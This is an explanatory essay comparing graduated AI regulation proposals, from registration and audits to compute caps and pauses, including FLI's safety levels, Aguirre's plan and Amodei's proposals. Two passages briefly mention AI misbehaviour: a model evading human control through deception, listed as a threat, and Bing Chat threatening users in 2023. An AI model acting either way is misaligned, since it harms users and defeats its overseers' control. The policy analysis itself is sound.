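# Graduated regulation of advanced AI: from registration and audits to compute limits and pauses

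## What are the tools, and what does it mean to put them in an order?

Under graduated regulation of advanced AI, governments arrange their rules for AI developers by severity. They start with light duties, such as registering a model with a public authority, or apply them to many developers, and they reserve heavy restrictions, such as a limit on computing power or a halt to training, for later or for a few developers. The rules cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. By late 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws of the light kind, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. Three proposed federal laws would let a regulator block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

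The proposals target a fairly narrow set of harms. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for American lawmakers, sorts the harms of AI into six groups. Other kinds of law mostly cover five of them (disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance, economic harm from automation, psychological harm). Graduated schemes address the sixth, security threats. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, one that can mount catastrophic cyberattacks, and one that evades human control through deception. Newer proposals add AI that speeds up AI research. If each model helps build a better successor, capabilities may grow faster than anyone can test them. Some proposals would pause this "recursive self-improvement" outright, though Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over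 Frontier AI Regulation*, wonders whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would already count.

### The tools

Disclosure, the mildest tool, means that a developer publishes information about its models and how it builds them, or gives that information to an authority. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, list what this could cover, including a model's intended uses, the developer's security measures and its procedure for shutting the model down. They suggest giving the full version to the authority and a redacted one to the public. Registration is narrower. A developer must give an authority set details of a model or a training run, before or after training. Casper and colleagues would require this even for models the developer never releases. Incident reporting is a duty to tell the authority promptly when something has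 gone seriously wrong.

In an audit, someone independent of the developer examines a model or the company against a stated standard. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

A licence is permission that a developer must get before doing something and that the authority can revoke. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to release a model, which resembles the approval of a medicine, from a licence to develop one, which resembles the special certificate that American law requires for testing an experimental aircraft. In some schemes the applicant must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

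Liability makes a developer pay the people its model harms. Under the usual American rule, the developer pays only if it was at fault, while under strict liability it pays regardless. LawAI treats liability as partly a response to harm and partly a way to prevent it, since the prospect of paying changes how companies behave beforehand.

The remaining tools are prohibitions. A quantitative risk limit is the maximum permitted probability of a defined harm over a defined period. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A version for AI might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may raise the likelihood of a cyberattack that costs a stated sum.

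A compute cap is an amount of computing power that nobody may exceed. It is usually set as the total number of FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) that may go into training a model. A cap can also apply to hardware, by limiting the speed of the machines that someone may own and use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations a second, enough for 16 of NVIDIA's A100 chips or five of its newer H100s.

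A pause is a halt to training or improving models, with a stated condition or date for ending it. A stop is a halt or prohibition with no planned end.

### Procedures and hard bounds

Disclosure, registration, incident reporting and audit are procedural measures. They require a developer to disclose, test or document things, but do not limit how much risk it may create or how much computing power it may use. Risk limits, compute caps, pauses and stops are hard bounds, which forbid a developer from exceeding a stated quantity or doing a stated thing. Casper and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "process" regulation, which limits how developers do what they do, and "substantive" regulation, which limits what they can do with their systems. In food law, a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation, and a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation.

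Liability doesn't fit well on either side, because it makes developers pay for harm without forbidding anything or requiring paperwork. It can still be tied to a procedure. In a scheme that the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out in Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes*, developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems face strict liability unless an agency or accredited auditor approves their safety case, in which case the ordinary fault-based rule applies.

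A licence more clearly combines procedure and prohibition. To apply for one, the developer follows a procedure of running tests, writing documents and answering questions. But the authority can refuse the licence, and a refusal prohibits that one model. A licensing law with a demanding examiner may therefore restrict developers more than a cap so high that none of them comes near it.

A risk limit, by contrast, is a hard bound on paper but can be weaker in practice. Koessler and colleagues describe how, in other industries, a company whose risk estimate exceeds the limit adds safety measures and then estimates again. They also think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, so they recommend that for now a limit should inform the decision, not determine it. Under such a rule, a developer must estimate the risk and reconsider its plans if the estimate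 exceeds the limit, but no estimate by itself requires it to stop.

### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which duties begin to apply, but it doesn't prohibit anything by itself. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe it as an initial filter, an easy way to identify models that need closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that crosses it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may continue training, whereas a cap at the same figure would require it to stop.

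Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. A real training run would need more chips or more time, because its chips do not work at full speed throughout.

People confuse thresholds with caps partly because writers use "threshold" for both. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares proposals for international agreements, distinguishes "strict" thresholds, above which an agreement prohibits the activity, from "regulated" ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. In that comparison, one proposal starts prohibition at 10²⁵ FLOP and two others start licensing there, while EU law uses the same figure but imposes neither. Someone who knows only that a plan "sets a threshold at 10²⁵" therefore knows very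 little about how strict it is.

It is also unclear which computing to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether a model's total should include only the main training run or also the computing used to refine and run the model afterwards. The answer can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold or a cap.

Many schemes include both a threshold and a cap. Aguirre's would require developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and would forbid runs above 10²⁷. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require monitoring above 10²² and prohibit runs above 10²⁴. The treaty's limits are a thousand times lower than Aguirre's, but both schemes leave a hundredfold range in which developers may work under supervision.

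### Four meanings of "graduated"

"Graduated" regulation can mean any of four things. The rules may tighten over time, with mild duties now and strict ones later. They may differ by tier, with stricter rules for more capable systems. They may tighten by trigger, with a stricter measure taking effect after a specified event or measurement, whatever the date. Or enforcement may escalate, so that a firm that does not comply faces a warning, then a fine, then suspension, then closure.

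*Keep The Future Human*, for example, sorts AI systems into tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system weak in all three faces no requirements. One strong in two of them needs registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before deployment. One strong in all three needs official approval of a safety plan before training. No system may exceed the compute cap until governments agree to lift it.

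Fixed compute tiers also tighten the rules for leading developers over time, without anyone amending the law, because growth in training compute moves those developers into higher tiers. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a developer that keeps up with the frontier goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three years.

The enforcement sense comes from outside AI. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book about business regulation in general, presents it as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then shuts the plant or suspends the licence, and at the tip revokes the licence permanently. The width of each layer represents the share of enforcement that happens there, so most enforcement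 is persuasion. The regulator can also move back down when a firm starts to cooperate. Braithwaite first made the argument in an earlier book, *To Punish or Persuade*.

Having so many steps makes the regulator's threats credible. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, because the sanction is out of proportion to almost any offence, and the station's owners know that. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine five offences of rising seriousness under a law with only two penalties, both suited to offences in the upper middle of the range. The two mildest offences go unpunished, since either penalty would look excessive, and the gravest is punished too lightly.

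They add a second pyramid for a whole industry, which starts with self-regulation. If the industry abuses that freedom, the state moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and the state ratifies and enforces them. After that, the state issues direct commands, first with discretion over punishment and finally without it. This is close to graduation by trigger, since the industry's own failure triggers the stricter regulation.

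In both pyramids, regulators respond to conduct, which limits what AI policy can borrow from them. A developer that obeys every rule stays at the base of the enforcement pyramid however capable its models become, whereas tiers are meant to apply to well-behaved developers too. In *Responsive regulation*, a short online account of the idea, Braithwaite describes a presumption in favour of trying the lower strategies until they fail. Waiting for a failure is riskier with a model that could help someone make a weapon than with nursing homes, where Braithwaite studied the method.

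The four senses can require very different things of the same developer. Northmere, an invented company, has just trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to release it on 1 March, in the second year of a new AI law. In February, a rival's model broke into a test network without human help. Northmere has filed two incident reports late and has already received a warning for the first. What it must do now depends on which kind of graduated law the country has.

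| Steps by | What the law provides | What Northmere must do on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Registration in years one and two, audits from year three, a risk limit from year five | Register, then release |
| Tier | An audit above 10²⁵ FLOP, a licence above 10²⁶, a ban above 10²⁷ | Pass an audit, then release |
| Trigger | Registration only, until any developer's model breaks into a network unaided; from then on, official approval before every release | Hold the model back until approval comes |
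| Enforcement | Registration and prompt incident reports for everyone; a warning for the first late report, a fine for the second, a suspension of releases for the third | Register, pay a fine, then release |

Under the law with steps by time, Northmere would face the same registration form whatever it had built, even a model a hundred times larger. Under the trigger law, Northmere lost the freedom to release its model because of what another company's model did. Under the enforcement law, Northmere has the same duties as its most careful competitor, and the only difference is the fine for its lateness. A legislature could combine all four, and Northmere would then have to register, pass the audit, pay the fine and wait for approval.

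To know which rule applies, the authority also needs different information under each of the four laws. It needs a count of operations for the tier law, test results from every developer for the trigger law, a record of past breaches for the enforcement law, and only the date for the law with steps by time.

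## Which orders have been proposed?

### The Future of Life Institute's four levels

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from technology, published a full set of graduated duties for AI developers on 30 October 2023, two days before Britain hosted a summit on AI safety. Its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) sorts AI systems into four "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. The institute took the descriptions of the lowest three from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic used similar levels in its own voluntary policy.

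| Level | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | No meaningful catastrophic risk, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | None | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to help anyone, or no better than a search engine | Register with the national authority | Pass safety audits by the authorities of every country where people can use the model |
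| ASL-3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy, or "very capable" status under the EU's AI Act | Get the national authority's approval for a safety plan | Get those authorities to accept an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level |
| ASL-4 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Potential to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does all economically valuable mental work as well as a human expert | Get an international agency's approval for a safety plan | Get the agency to certify a formal proof that the model meets its safety specifications |

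A model enters a level if it meets either the compute trigger or the capability trigger. A training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP falls under ASL-3 even if the finished model is harmless, and a small model falls under ASL-3 if it would help someone cause a catastrophe much more than a textbook would. ASL-2 has no compute trigger, and the developer must register before training, so it has to guess what the finished model will be able to do.

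A developer registers by submitting its plans for data, model and compute, and afterwards reports incidents. Auditors examine the model's behaviour and the developer's defences against theft. The institute modelled approvals on American drug regulation, in which the company has to convince government-appointed experts. Developers of any model above ASL-1 would also be liable for harm their models contribute to, even through a stolen copy.

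The requirements rise steeply at the top of the ladder. At ASL-3, the institute left governments to set the authorised level of risk. At ASL-4, the developer must prove, among other things, that its model is aligned with human values, a property nobody has yet defined precisely enough to prove. Until the international agency exists, an ASL-4 system would also need approval from the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto it. In practice, these requirements come close to a ban. A leading developer would reach ASL-4 quickly, since going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP takes about twenty months at the growth rate Heim and Koessler reported.

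These measures would apply once governments had acted. Until then, the institute asked for an immediate pause on every system that did not meet the standards. Its strictest measure was therefore the interim default, which developers could end through registration, audits and approvals. By contrast, Anthropic's voluntary policy let development continue by default for as long as the company considered it safe.

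Taken literally, the pause also covered models well below the frontier, because an ASL-2 model could not pass a government audit in a country with nobody to carry one out. The institute plays this down in its closing lines, where it writes "let's not pause AI" and asks only that developers stop training ever-larger models until those models meet reasonable standards. In March 2023 it had organised an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months on the largest experiments. The October policy replaced that minimum period with a condition.

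### A scorecard of 17 positions

The same document contains a scorecard of 17 positions on AI governance, from a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen to a compromise version of the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute gave each position a tick or a cross for each measure on a list. By its marks, 11 positions asked for registration, 9 for third-party audits, 7 for putting the burden on developers to show that their systems are safe, 7 for liability rules, 4 for quantitative risk bounds and 4 for compute limits. These counts leave out three American regulators, of drugs, aviation and nuclear power, which the institute added for comparison.

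Every position in the table that includes audits also includes registration, and every position that includes a burden of proof also includes audits. Six positions include a risk bound, a compute limit or both, and five of those six also include registration, audits and a burden of proof.

The exception is the AI Treaty open letter, which has ticks for risk bounds and compute limits but crosses for registration, audits, burden of proof and liability. This may be because an open letter can propose a compute limit without explaining how anyone would check it. A government that signed such a treaty would soon need developers to report how much compute they use.

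The tally suggests that in the autumn of 2023 procedures had broader support than hard bounds, at least among the positions the institute chose to include. It is much weaker evidence about order, because the ticks don't show when each measure would be introduced. An article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, listed as "Shut it All Down", has a tick in every column, but it is clearly not a plan to start with registration. The scorecard has no column for pauses, so the institute's row does not show its own demand for an immediate one.

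Two of the rows are versions of the same European law, and a company's internal policy counts as much as an American president's executive order. Without one of the European rows, the totals for registration, audits and burden of proof would be 10, 8 and 6, which doesn't change the overall pattern.

The institute marked its own policy as lacking compute limits, which is consistent with the policy's use of 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP as thresholds, not caps.

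### The institute's later tiers

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (February 2025) would make any system trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP illegal until governments jointly agree to lift the limit. Under the institute's 2023 proposal, the developer of such a system would have had to apply to an international agency.

Below the cap, a system's tier depends on how many of the three properties used in Keep The Future Human it has: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, scores one, because it is better than any human at a single narrow task. OpenAI's o3 model scores two, for generality and intelligence.

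A system that scores one needs a safety audit before deployment but no registration. A system that scores two must be registered before training, and national authorities must accept a numerical risk assessment before it is deployed. Audits therefore start one tier lower than registration, the reverse of the usual order. This makes some sense because a narrow system may need testing before people rely on it, even if no authority needs advance notice of its training.

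A system that scores three needs an approved safety plan before training and a formal proof of safety before deployment. The institute no longer lists alignment with human values among the things to prove. It also suggests that a developer could have AI write ordinary code that comes with a proof, and deploy that code in place of a neural network that does the same job but that nobody can verify.

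### Aguirre's plan

The institute also published Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, whose tiers are nearly the same, so the two proposals are not independent support for a tiered order. The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* adds a plan for bringing the tools into force.

Aguirre argues that governments must prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and manage the powerful general systems that already exist. Prevention requires a clear rule that governments can verify and enforce, which compute caps provide. Managing existing systems involves many grey areas and depends more on capable institutions. Licences and liability mostly serve this second purpose, although they also discourage or block the riskiest systems below the cap.

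The plan has four parts, which would take effect at different speeds. The first is compute accounting. A standards body would define how to count the compute used to train and run a model, and developers would report the totals to an agency. This requirement would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or run at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 1,000 H100 chips. At that speed, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about four months. At first, developers would submit well-documented, good-faith estimates every quarter. The requirements would then tighten in phases until every output of a model carried a cryptographic record of the compute that went into it.

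The second part caps both total compute and running speed. The caps depend on the reported figures, but they apply alongside the plan's other parts, not only after licensing has failed or a disaster has happened.

Licensing would take longer, since it needs an agency, a method of assessing risk and people who can audit safety cases. A developer would only have to notify the authority at the lowest tier, but at the highest it would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before starting development.

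Aguirre proposes using liability to govern AI until regulation arrives. Developers can already be liable for damage, so Aguirre argues that a legislature could impose strict liability for the most dangerous systems at once, without waiting for detailed technical standards. This liability would also be "joint and several", meaning that a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. A judge could order a halt to activities that clearly endanger the public. Once regulation was in place, a developer could avoid strict liability by complying with it.

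Keep The Future Human describes an example rollout that begins with a pause. The American government asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the compute cap, and urges other countries to do the same. Within about a year, it requires developers to register large runs and requires chip makers to build in controls that let an outside party approve or refuse large computations. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and set up an international agency. The agency can later lower the cap if algorithms improve, or raise it if safety guarantees become strong enough.

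This opening pause is much narrower than the one the institute wanted in 2023, since it affects only runs near or above the cap. The United States may also lift it if other countries refuse to follow. In both plans, though, a halt comes before registration, which the tables of tiers don't show.

### Amodei's successive proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved in the opposite direction, from mild measures to stricter ones, as the risks have become clearer. He did not publish the whole order in advance, so readers have to piece it together from a series of statements.

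The earliest step was transparency. On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a California bill on frontier developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recounts that the company also supported New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. He wanted such laws to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents.

In the same essay, from June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing. A qualified third party would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

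Anthropic's accompanying summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would increase with repeated violations, and policymakers could start with a lighter version of the rules and adapt it as models improve. The full framework (Anthropic, 2026) leaves open a later switch from a compute threshold to one based on capabilities, since dangerous models may come to need less compute.

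Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary if AI came to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". He described this condition in general terms but named no measurement that would show when it had been met.

The next proposal came on 12 September, a date that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, records. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps for slowing the growth of capabilities:

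- Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- Companies in democracies, with help from their governments, agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei added that these steps need not happen strictly in order. The essay links to Amodei's July 2023 testimony to the US Senate in favour of regulation. Three months later, the institute's scorecard gave Anthropic a cross for every binding measure from registration to compute limits. The institute had scored the company's internal safety policy, which is a poor guide to what laws the company wanted.

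*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation on 30 November 2026 based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The proposed government power to block covered deployment in June and expanded in November to include training inside the company.

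The speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) gives the period as 60 to 90 days. Under the pacing principle, as Parekh summarises it, the law would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that lack matching gains in safety and security. Both are hard limits, so Amodei's proposals had gone from disclosure to prohibition in under fifteen months, although he still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

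Amodei and Aguirre also use liability differently. Aguirre's plan would release developers from strict liability if they comply. Amodei would make liability depend on fault from the start, so he offers no such reward for compliance. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them.

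### One model under each proposal

Suppose the fictional company Northmere now plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model will be general and as good as human experts, but unable to act without a person's direction. Northmere earns $800 million a year from AI. Suppose also that each proposal, considered one at a time, is fully in force.

Under the institute's 2023 policy, compute alone puts the model in ASL-3, which means Northmere needs approval for its safety plan before training. Under the 2025 standards, the model has two of the three properties, so Northmere only has to register before training. In both cases, national authorities must accept its risk assessment before release.

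Under Aguirre's plan, Northmere registers, reports its compute and stays below the cap. It needs a safety case and independent audits before it releases its model, and it can ask for fault-based liability because the model is passive.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let Northmere train the model without permission, but the government could block its release after testing. Under the November principles, Northmere would also have to assess the risks when training began and admit evaluators to its offices, and the government could stop the training itself. If the finished model were much more capable than earlier ones, Northmere would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.

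The proposals are most similar in their use of tiers and differ most in the order of their measures. Two start with a halt, while Amodei's starts with disclosure.

| Proposal | By time | By tier | By trigger | By enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Yes, strictest first: a pause until systems meet the standards | Yes, four levels | No; its "triggers" only decide a model's level | No |
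| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | No | Yes, by number of properties, with a compute cap at the top | No | No |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Yes: reporting becomes stricter, and liability covers the wait for licences; the example rollout starts with a pause | Yes, nearly the same tiers | Partly: better algorithms can lead to a lower cap, and other countries' refusal can end the pause | No; penalties depend on how serious the misconduct is |
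| Amodei and Anthropic, 2025–2026 | Yes, mildest first, through successive proposals | Barely: one threshold for compute and company size | Yes, from November 2026: a much more capable model starts a waiting period | Yes, from June 2026: fines rise with repeated violations |

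## Why begin with procedures?

Five arguments favour starting with registration, disclosure and audits, as Amodei did, before setting hard bounds. Regulators don't yet know what to limit, and they can't enforce a limit on developers they don't know about. Precise rules go out of date. Procedural requirements are less burdensome than prohibitions and easier to pass into law. All five arguments support some delay before hard bounds, but some justify a much longer delay than others.

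### Regulators don't know what to limit

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why he favoured transparency laws before anything stricter, drawing on two older ideas. One is the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, in forms no central authority can collect. An AI regulator faces a smaller version of this problem, because the engineers who trained a model know far more than any official about how it fails and which safeguards work. An official who sets limits without their knowledge may impose heavy costs and still miss the danger.

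The other idea is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, governments can steer it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, companies and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

According to Amodei, Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously by itself, but not what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He thought a detailed law would probably have produced pointless work, because Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy had done so. When a company sets requirements for future models in advance, he writes, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort (a figure that seems more illustrative than measured), while some of the biggest risks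 are left out. A legislature also takes much longer to rewrite a law than a company takes to rewrite its policy. Amodei therefore wanted disclosure first, so that lawmakers could use the evidence to aim later laws at the worst risks.

The Collingridge dilemma warns against acting late as much as against acting early. Disclosure avoids the dilemma only if the knowledge arrives while control is still easy, and Amodei's account suggests there may be little time. About nine months after California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. His main example of the new evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that made the risks to computer security obvious. He doesn't credit any disclosure law with revealing those risks.

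Casper and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive limits, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing understanding. They list fifteen goals, including registration, independent risk assessments, reports on compute use and protection for whistleblowers. None depends on a view about which risk is worst, so a legislature can adopt them before it decides.

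They also explain why evidence won't accumulate without such rules. Companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Lawyers warn engineers against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may read the document to a jury. A duty to document risks removes the advantage of keeping quiet, especially if courts can compare one developer's records with its competitors'. A good safety record can also mislead people, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

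But not every procedural law produces evidence. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) criticises proposals in Utah and Washington that would make companies remind users, as often as every hour, that their companion is an AI. Many state laws of this kind do too little to collect data on whether they work, and lack a sunset clause, an expiry date that forces legislators to look at the results. The information argument supports registration and audits much better than it supports hourly reminders.

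There is also no natural point at which the evidence is complete. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation by asking for more research. A developer that has filed every required report can do the same by arguing that the reports are inconclusive. To prevent this, a legislature would have to specify in advance what finding would trigger a limit. Neither Amodei's June essay nor the list of fifteen goals specifies one.

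### A cap needs a register

A government that caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP has to know which developers own enough chips to exceed the cap, how they count their operations and what they are running. Otherwise it may learn of a violation only when the finished model appears. Inspectors enforcing a pause would need much the same information.

Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and found that as of February 2025 only China, the EU and South Korea had registration requirements. None of the seven fully required developers to report their use of compute, so a cap on compute enacted that month would have relied heavily on developers' honesty.

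This argument shows that registration can't come later than the cap, but it doesn't show that registration should come much earlier. A legislature can create both in one statute, just as one traffic law can require number plates and set a speed limit. An authority could also start with the companies that make advanced chips or run large data centres, which are easier to find than a training run. It already knows who the leading developers are, so it can ask them to halt while it builds the register, as in Keep The Future Human's example rollout. That rollout allows about a year for registration, which suggests roughly how long a delay this argument can justify.

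### Broad principles before precise rules

Lawmakers can state a duty broadly ("AI systems should be safe and secure") or precisely (developers must run a particular test in a particular way). *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles and making the law more specific over time. Precise rules are easier and less expensive to enforce, and they give developers more certainty about what is required. But they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better.

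The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues set out openly:

- People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks are changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
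- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Someone who rejects these assumptions may reasonably prefer more rules from the start.

Two of the assumptions are enough to make the plan risky. If developers' interests differ from the public's and regulators know little, a duty to be "safe" lets developers decide what safe means. Schuett and colleagues therefore want regulators and outside parties to closely monitor how developers comply, and governments to build expertise urgently. A government that adopted the principles but neglected oversight would have something close to self-regulation. A weak regulator may even do better with a crude numerical rule, since comparing a reported compute total with 10²⁶ FLOP takes less skill than judging a safety case.

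Moving from principles to rules is also different from moving from procedures to hard bounds. A procedural requirement can be precise, such as a duty to run a specified test, and a prohibition can be vague, such as a duty not to release an unsafe model. A legislature could therefore follow this advice by banning unsafe releases immediately and working out the details later. The argument counts mainly against setting a *numerical* limit early, because a number is about as specific as a rule can be.

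*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* makes a similar recommendation for new technologies in general, with regulators updating their rules as they learn. It also lists the possibility of extreme losses among the features that may call for special treatment, since regulators can't wait until after a catastrophe to learn.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

Mistakes with procedures usually do less harm than mistakes with limits. If the compute threshold for a procedure is too low, some harmless developers fill in unnecessary forms, whereas a cap that is too low denies everyone the models it blocks. Casper and colleagues add that the most burdensome items on their list, such as risk assessments, were ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to.

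Smaller firms may find the paperwork harder to manage. Several laws exempt developers with annual revenue below $500 million, but Frazier reports that startups dispute whether this spares them the extra costs.

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a LawAI working paper, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest a way to limit the cost for everyone. They expect AI systems to take over much compliance work, such as testing models, watching for incidents, writing reports and corresponding with regulators. A legislature could therefore pass a rule now with what they call an "automatability trigger", so that it takes effect only once AI can do most of the resulting work cheaply. They describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the argument over regulating AI, so the idea is partly a compromise.

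Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports certain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in compute and would make it at least 50% likelier, or 50% cheaper, for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. At present, human experts do much of the testing for this, which a small firm may be unable to afford. The law would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test exists that:

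- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- costs no more than $10,000 per model;
- is available to every affected firm on fair terms;
- produces a summary that a person can easily check.

The price would be at most a thousandth of the cost of the compute. The accuracy requirement is much harder to meet. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, an examiner would have to try it on about 300 models already known to be dangerous and see no misses. There probably aren't that many distinct ones, though examiners could make variants of a few. The Secretary has some discretion and might accept weaker proof, but a cautious Secretary might never bring the law into effect.

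O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that such a rule could take effect too late if dangerous capabilities appear before the AI that makes compliance cheap. The trigger depends on the cost of compliance, regardless of the danger. A legislature could reduce this risk by adding a fixed start date that applies if no suitable test exists by then.

Automation also can't remove every cost. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a required six-month wait before a developer may distribute its most advanced weights, which better software can't shorten. As AI improves, audits and reports should therefore become cheaper relative to pauses and waiting periods. This strengthens the cost argument for procedures, though an automatability trigger would postpone many procedures too.

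### What legislatures will pass

Amodei admits that politics influenced the order too. He writes that transparency laws, controls on chip exports and data on jobs weren't enough, but had "felt like all that was possible". Most policymakers were looking at what AI could do at the time and saw no need for more.

California's experience seems to support this. On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a successor that focuses on transparency. Both bills used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. But two decisions by one governor are limited evidence, and a lot about AI changed in the year between them.

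A mild law can make a stricter one easier to pass, since the government then has staff, records and some experience. Opponents of regulation call this a slippery slope. Casper and colleagues agree that reporting duties may lead to tougher laws, but they think this is fine if it happens because the reported information persuades lawmakers. Mild laws might also make stricter ones less likely, because legislators who can tell voters that they have dealt with AI may turn to something else.

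Political feasibility also changes. By June 2026, Amodei thought that clear evidence of danger and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually willing to act, which he called a window of opportunity. If such windows are brief, a government that uses one to pass only a registration law may have to wait years for the next. It could instead pass a law granting powers it doesn't yet intend to use. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that if transformative AI is possible, the case for radical efforts to keep options open is overwhelming.

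### A worked example

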